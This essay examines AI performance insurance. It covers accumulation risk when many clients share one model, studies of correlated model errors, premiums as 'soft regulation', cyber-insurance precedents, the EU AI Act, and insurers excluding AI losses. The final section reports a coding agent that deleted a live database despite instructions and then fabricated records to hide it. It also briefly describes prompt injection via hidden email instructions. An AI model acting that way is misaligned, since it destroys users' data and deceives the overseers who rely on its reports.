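An insurer could estimate the risk of each policy correctly and still go bankrupt if many policies led to claims at once. Insurers call this accumulation risk.

Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, each with a 5% chance of a €500,000 loss in a year. The expected total is €2.5 million. If the failures are independent, about five policies will pay out in a typical year, and the total will stay at or below €5 million in roughly 99% of years. If all 100 clients instead use the same language model and fail only when it does, all at once, the expected total is still €2.5 million, but there is a 95% chance of paying nothing and a 5% chance of paying €50 million. An insurer that charged €35,000 per policy would collect €3.5 million a year either way. With the shared model, it would look very profitable for years and then owe more than fourteen times its annual premiums.

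Spreading the clients over four models, with 25 on each, reduces the chance of losing €25 million or more in a year to about 1.4%, provided the models fail independently.

Real portfolios lie in between, partly because performance cover pays only above a threshold. If an update raises every client's error rate from 2% to 2.8%, the insurer pays nothing if the thresholds are 3%, but pays on every policy if they are 2.5%. Tight thresholds attract buyers, but they make it more likely that a small shared decline in performance will trigger all the policies at once.

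### How closely models' errors are related

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) tried to measure how strongly different models' errors are correlated. They looked at three situations and treated a correlation above 0.7 as strong. The researchers all worked for Munich Re or its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler. Von Gablenz wasn't an author, but in his interview he describes this line of research as Munich Re's.

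In the first, developers train different kinds of model on the same data. On Californian house prices, every pair of models had positively correlated errors. The correlation was strong among three methods, two of which combine many decision trees, and two neural networks also made similar errors. On photographs, image-recognition networks made errors similar to each other's but not to those of the simpler methods. Correlations were more widespread among eight language models that the researchers adapted to judge the tone of financial news. Those models came from several developers, so buying from different companies may spread the risk less than the four-model example assumes.

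In the second situation, models share a method and a dataset but use slightly different inputs. The researchers built eight house-price models, each missing one variable. The models' errors were all moderately to strongly correlated, and the correlations were strongest among models that kept location and income, the best predictors of price.

In the third, developers adapt the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model, to different tasks. Image models built on one family of foundation models made fewer errors than those built on another, whatever the task. When the researchers switched foundation models for text tasks, performance on financial tone and on emotion rose and fell together, while performance on sorting news by topic was less closely linked to either.

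These results are suggestive, but they don't measure whether different clients' models would perform badly in the same year, which is what an insurer most needs to know. In the first two situations, the models judged the same cases, while two insured lenders mostly value different houses. The third comparison shows that a weak foundation model tends to be weak at several tasks, which a buyer can find out beforehand. It doesn't show how many clients would suffer if a good model suddenly got worse. Li and colleagues also used small samples and didn't try to make the models as accurate as possible, and they limit their conclusions to the models and data they tested. Von Gablenz goes further when he says the company has "quantified" how such correlations can amplify systemic failures.

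### Limiting shared losses

In the Munich Re interview, von Gablenz accepts that "the potential for systemic risk grows" as companies hand more essential processes to AI. He says Munich Re uses its research in its own "pricing, underwriting, and accumulation controls", but he doesn't describe the controls. An obvious one would be to record which foundation model each client depends on and cap the total cover for each model. If 100 clients of one model each bought the €15 million maximum that Mosaic offers, the insurers' combined exposure would be €1.5 billion.

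Leung and colleagues infer from aiSure's public description that Munich Re also limits what it will pay under each guarantee, charges more as a client uses the model more, and receives regular performance reports, which could help it spot a cluster of failures early. They think these measures help Munich Re but don't solve the problem for the market. No product they examined covers losses that accumulate across many insurers' clients. The Stack reports that Aon, an insurance broker, told the Financial Times that insurers lack the capacity for "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

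Insurers face similar concentrations of risk with hurricanes, and pass part of it to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a storm of a stated strength strikes. Leung and colleagues explain that nobody has done this for foundation models because there is no accepted measure of how badly a language model has failed, as wind speed is for a hurricane. An outage is easy to detect and may cost clients little, whereas a slight increase in false answers could go unnoticed for months and cost them far more.

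## Insurance premiums as a check on AI quality, alongside regulation

According to Munich Re's English summary of his interview with China Banking and Insurance News, von Gablenz sees insurance as a complement to a company's own governance, with the premium acting as "soft regulation". The original interview doesn't seem to be available online, so it is unclear how he supported the phrase or whether he qualified it.

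Presumably he means an insurer charges more for a model it expects to perform badly. The higher price gives the maker a reason to improve the model, and managers who couldn't judge the statistics themselves can take it as a warning. This fits his advice, in his interview with Munich Re, that companies should manage AI as rigorously as financial controls. He hasn't suggested that insurance could replace regulation.

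The argument works only if insurers can tell good models from bad ones and charge accordingly. The difference in premiums also has to be large enough to change what AI companies do, and the losses insurers cover have to resemble the harms regulators worry about.

### Whether insurers can judge a model

Insurers at least have a reason to judge carefully, since they lose money when they are wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with firms that sell assessments of AI systems. By some estimates the UK alone has more than 500 such firms. Few if any hold national accreditation, and these firms lose little money if a model they approved later fails.

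Trout and colleagues also point to nuclear power. Insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report from the same period gave a figure of once in 20,000 years. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. They had very little data, so their accuracy is an encouraging precedent for AI.

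But AI changes much faster than reactors. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that a coding agent can complete without help doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, that length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy, and the insurer's initial assessment would soon be out of date.

Many underwriters may also be too optimistic about their clients. In a survey of the Lloyd's insurance market, nearly half thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, which may explain part of the gap. Munich Re is probably better placed than most insurers because its own data scientists examine each model.

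### Whether the premium follows quality

An insurer that judges a model correctly may still charge the wrong price, because it has to compete for customers. A news item on Risk.net's *Bridging the divide* page reports that competition pushed cyber insurance premiums down in 2025, even though attacks became more frequent and more severe. Premiums for AI cover could fall in the same way if many insurers enter the market at once.

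The premium also depends on factors other than the model's quality, such as the threshold, the limit and the size of the test, so a start-up may pay more than an established rival with a worse model.

Outsiders rarely see the premium. A bank choosing between two fraud detectors doesn't know what either vendor pays for insurance, but it does know what accuracy each one promises. If a 99% guarantee is too expensive to insure, a vendor may offer 98% instead, and the bank can compare that with the other vendor's promise. The premium can therefore indirectly affect what customers see, but only if they negotiate a guarantee, and people whose mortgage applications a model rejects never see one.

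Another difficulty is that Munich Re, according to von Gablenz, is comfortable with high error rates as long as the premium reflects them. A predictably poor model can therefore be insured, so insurance is useful for showing that a model performs as promised, but not that the model is good.

Munich Re replies that it reviews every model before offering cover, so that only reliable products obtain it. "Reliable" probably has to mean that the model performs as its maker promised, or the review would conflict with von Gablenz's statement. A vendor with a 10% error rate must also find a customer who accepts that figure. Requiring the customer's acceptance is a reasonable safeguard when the customer bears the consequences of the errors, but a poor one when someone else does.

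### Whether the price difference is large enough

In the invented valuation example, the model got 2% of 10,000 valuations wrong and the policy paid €5,000 for each error above a 3% threshold. The expected payout was €25,000 a year, nearly all of it due to the risk of drift.

Suppose the maker could halve the model's error rate at a cost of €100,000. This would prevent about 100 errors a year, saving its customers €500,000. But the expected payout was only €25,000 to begin with, so the saving on the premium would cover at most about a quarter of the cost. The maker might still improve the model to win customers, but the saving on the premium wouldn't justify the cost by itself.

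If the policy paid from the first error, the expected payout would fall by about €500,000, and the premium would give the maker a strong incentive. So "soft regulation" describes this design much better than the one with a threshold, where the premium mainly rewards a company for preventing drift or noticing it quickly.

Insurance discounts have accompanied better practice in medicine. Faced with rising claims in the 1970s, American anaesthetists and their malpractice insurers began to pool claims records to find out what was going wrong. Trout and colleagues report that anaesthetists who adopted the resulting practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The discounts can't explain the whole decline, since anaesthetists also learned from the pooled records what to change. AI insurers have no comparable shared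 record of claims.

### Whether insured losses match the harms that matter

A performance guarantee protects the vendor's customer, but the same model may harm other people. If a policy for a credit model pays only when more borrowers default than expected, the insurer loses nothing when the model wrongly rejects a good borrower. The prospect of a lower premium would then encourage the vendor to make the model more cautious, even though it would reject more good borrowers.

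Liability cover can correct this to some extent, because it pays when an outsider sues. In *Mind the Gap*, Munich Re cites a tutoring company that settled with a regulator for $365,000 after its hiring model discriminated against older applicants. An insurer that covers such claims has a reason to check for discrimination. But this only works where the law makes someone pay. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on a draft Californian report (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025) argue that insurance is unlikely to make AI companies bear the costs they cause unless they are also liable for them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that the AI safety law California later passed doesn't focus on liability and limits financial penalties to $1 million.

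Premiums also can't reflect damage above a policy's limit. Under Mosaic's €15 million limit, a failure that causes €20 million of damage costs the insurer as much as one that causes €2 billion. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes a similar point about AI developers. If a system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its maker and exceed any plausible policy, so the maker has no financial reason to care whether the harm could be even worse. The article proposes that courts could award punitive damages against a company for taking such a risk, even when the harm it caused was smaller.

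### Whether cyber insurance improved security

Von Gablenz expects AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did, and others cite cyber insurance as evidence that insurers can raise standards. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that gives only its authors' views, describes how applicants for cyber insurance answer long questionnaires about their security and pay less if they have good safeguards. It concludes that this improved protection across the industry, but doesn't measure the improvement.

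Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers in the 2010s with making it standard to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Trout and colleagues agree that insurers eventually spread the practice, but think they did so too late. In their view, competition had left underwriters with too little leverage to insist on it, and earlier adoption could have reduced the surge in ransomware that drove premiums up sharply in 2020 and 2021.

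Insurers probably made some companies more secure, but it is hard to say by how much, because companies had other reasons to adopt the same measures, including the attacks themselves. Insurers also seem to have had the most influence when they made a safeguard a condition of cover. This supports von Gablenz's argument less than it first appears to, because he emphasises charging more for a weak model, whereas these insurers could refuse a client outright.

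### Forecasts for the AI insurance market

Von Gablenz forecasts that AI insurance could outgrow cyber insurance, but he gives no date. Trout and colleagues put worldwide cyber premiums at about $16 billion a year, more than three times what Deloitte projects for AI insurance by 2032. If Deloitte is right, AI insurance would take well over six years to overtake cyber.

According to Trout and colleagues, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, found that more than 90% of business leaders wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. But survey answers don't commit anyone to buying, and few customers bought aiSure in its first years.

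The size of the market will also depend on what counts as AI insurance. Leung and colleagues list insurers, such as Coalition and AXA XL, that have added AI risks to their cyber policies. If most insurers do this, businesses could have plenty of cover for AI errors while the market for standalone AI policies stays small.

Cyber insurance is a mixed model for AI insurance. According to figures Trout and colleagues cite, insurance pays for only 28% of the losses in an average breach, even among insured businesses. Insurers also pass about half of their cyber premiums on to reinsurers. A similar market for AI would therefore suit a reinsurer like Munich Re, even if it left customers with large gaps in their cover.

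### The EU AI Act and accuracy

Von Gablenz doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the EU's AI Act. His predecessor Berger discussed it in an April 2025 podcast, *Global AI Regulations and Their Impact on Industry Leaders*, which contrasts the EU's regulation of AI by level of risk with American reliance on lawsuits. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, describes the Act's aims in *The AI Act in the Insurance Sector* as promoting trustworthy AI and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

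Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The maker must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy, because an acceptable error rate for sorting job applications may be unacceptable for a medical device.

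These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Much of aiSure's business may fall outside Article 15 even then. The Act treats models that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud, and fraud detection was the first use that Munich Re insured. For such models, binding promises about accuracy may still come mainly from contracts.

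Complying with the Act is also different from meeting a guarantee. Suppose a maker follows every rule and sells a lender a credit model that is 95% accurate. If the economy then changes and accuracy falls to 90%, the maker may not have broken the law, but the lender has lost money and a guarantee could compensate it. The model could also stay at 95%, triggering no payout, while the maker breaks the law by failing to keep records or provide for human oversight. The regulator could fine the maker, but the lender wouldn't receive the money.

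Insurance and regulation could still support each other. Once makers have to publish an accuracy figure, a customer could ask them to guarantee it, and an insurer would have a reason to check whether it was realistic. This seems a stronger reason to use insurance alongside regulation than the premium alone.

### Insurers that exclude AI losses

Many insurers, by contrast, are moving to exclude AI losses from their policies. Leung and colleagues report that Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and trustees. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators had approved more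 than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal".

An exclusion can have a much greater effect than a higher premium, since some businesses won't use AI without insurance. But a blanket exclusion applies equally to carefully and carelessly tested models, so it gives nobody a reason to improve. The article on the OECD's site therefore proposes that insurers cover AI on the condition that clients manage its risks properly, for instance by testing for bias and planning for incidents.

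The same article says that before 2008, insurers guaranteed complex mortgage investments they didn't understand, which made the investments look safer and helped them spread. The article uses this example to argue for stricter conditions. The example also shows a risk in treating premiums as a signal of quality, because insurance can give buyers false confidence if the insurer has misjudged the risk.

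Trout and colleagues think insurers are right to remove AI risks from policies that were never priced for them, but should sell explicit cover for those risks instead. Munich Re does something close to this with aiSure.

Armilla sells explicit AI cover but avoids medical diagnosis and mental health altogether, according to AFP's story in Digital Journal. AFP also reports that it tests a model for vulnerabilities and checks the client's risk management against international standards before offering a policy. March (2025), in *First-of-Its-Kind Insurance Targets Costly AI Hallucinations in Customer Service and Beyond*, reports that several Lloyd's insurers underwrite Armilla's liability policy. The law firm Browne Jacobson describes that policy as designed for models whose performance has declined over time, so it overlaps with Munich Re's aiSure. Both companies examine the model first, but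 Armilla has named uses it won't insure, whereas von Gablenz has publicly stressed the wide range of error rates Munich Re will accept.

### Agents and catastrophic risk

Performance cover works best when errors are frequent and of similar size, but an agent's errors may be rare and vary widely in size. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a live database after being told to make no changes, then invented about 4,000 records to hide the loss. An agent that did this once in 10,000 tasks would have an error rate of 0.01%, which would seem excellent in a performance guarantee.

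Their data is noisy but supports this. From 2023 to 2025, reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% overall. Over a similar period, the worst cases went from an invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. A premium based mainly on the error rate would have fallen while the largest possible losses rose.

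The way a company sets up an agent also affects its risk. An agent is open to attack if it can see private data, read messages from strangers and send messages of its own, because a stranger's email can contain hidden instructions to send the data out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this attack. Leung and colleagues found no public insurance product that appears to base its price directly on whether an agent has all three, though removing one is the kind of improvement that "soft regulation" ought to reward.

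Some insurers do advertise cover for agents. Leung and colleagues examined 55 AI threats and judged from marketing material that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, covers 44 of them, Armilla 30 and aiSure 12. Pan (2026), in *海外再保险高管谈科技保险*, reports that an executive at Swiss Re, a rival of Munich Re, told a Beijing conference in October 2026 that AI was beginning to carry out tasks by itself and that this placed new demands on insurance.

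Trout and colleagues set out the most ambitious plan in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. They want insurers to share data on incidents, agree on technical standards, test agents repeatedly during a policy and use the results to set premiums. They believe this could let a single company buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030. GovAI's summary of the paper lists the shared systems they think insurers need. GovAI is a research institute, but the lead author and several others work for AIUC, which would benefit from a larger market. Three of them, Trout, Dattani and Kvist, had already argued in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurance can make AI safer.

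Even they think private insurers will offer only some cover for catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen or a loss of control over advanced AI. They suggest covering the larger ones with catastrophe bonds, government support and a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators built up a similar system in which they inspect one another's plants and pay less for insurance if they do well. Because members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, each has a reason to press the others to be careful.

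Von Gablenz hasn't publicly addressed either agents or catastrophes on this scale. He has discussed systemic risk, errors that compound when models interact, and bodily harm in healthcare. The AFP story that quotes him is largely about agents, but his remarks concern statistical models in general. The article on the OECD's site mentions agents only in passing. Armilla's head of policy told AFP that agents challenge the basic logic of existing insurance because companies use them to replace human oversight.
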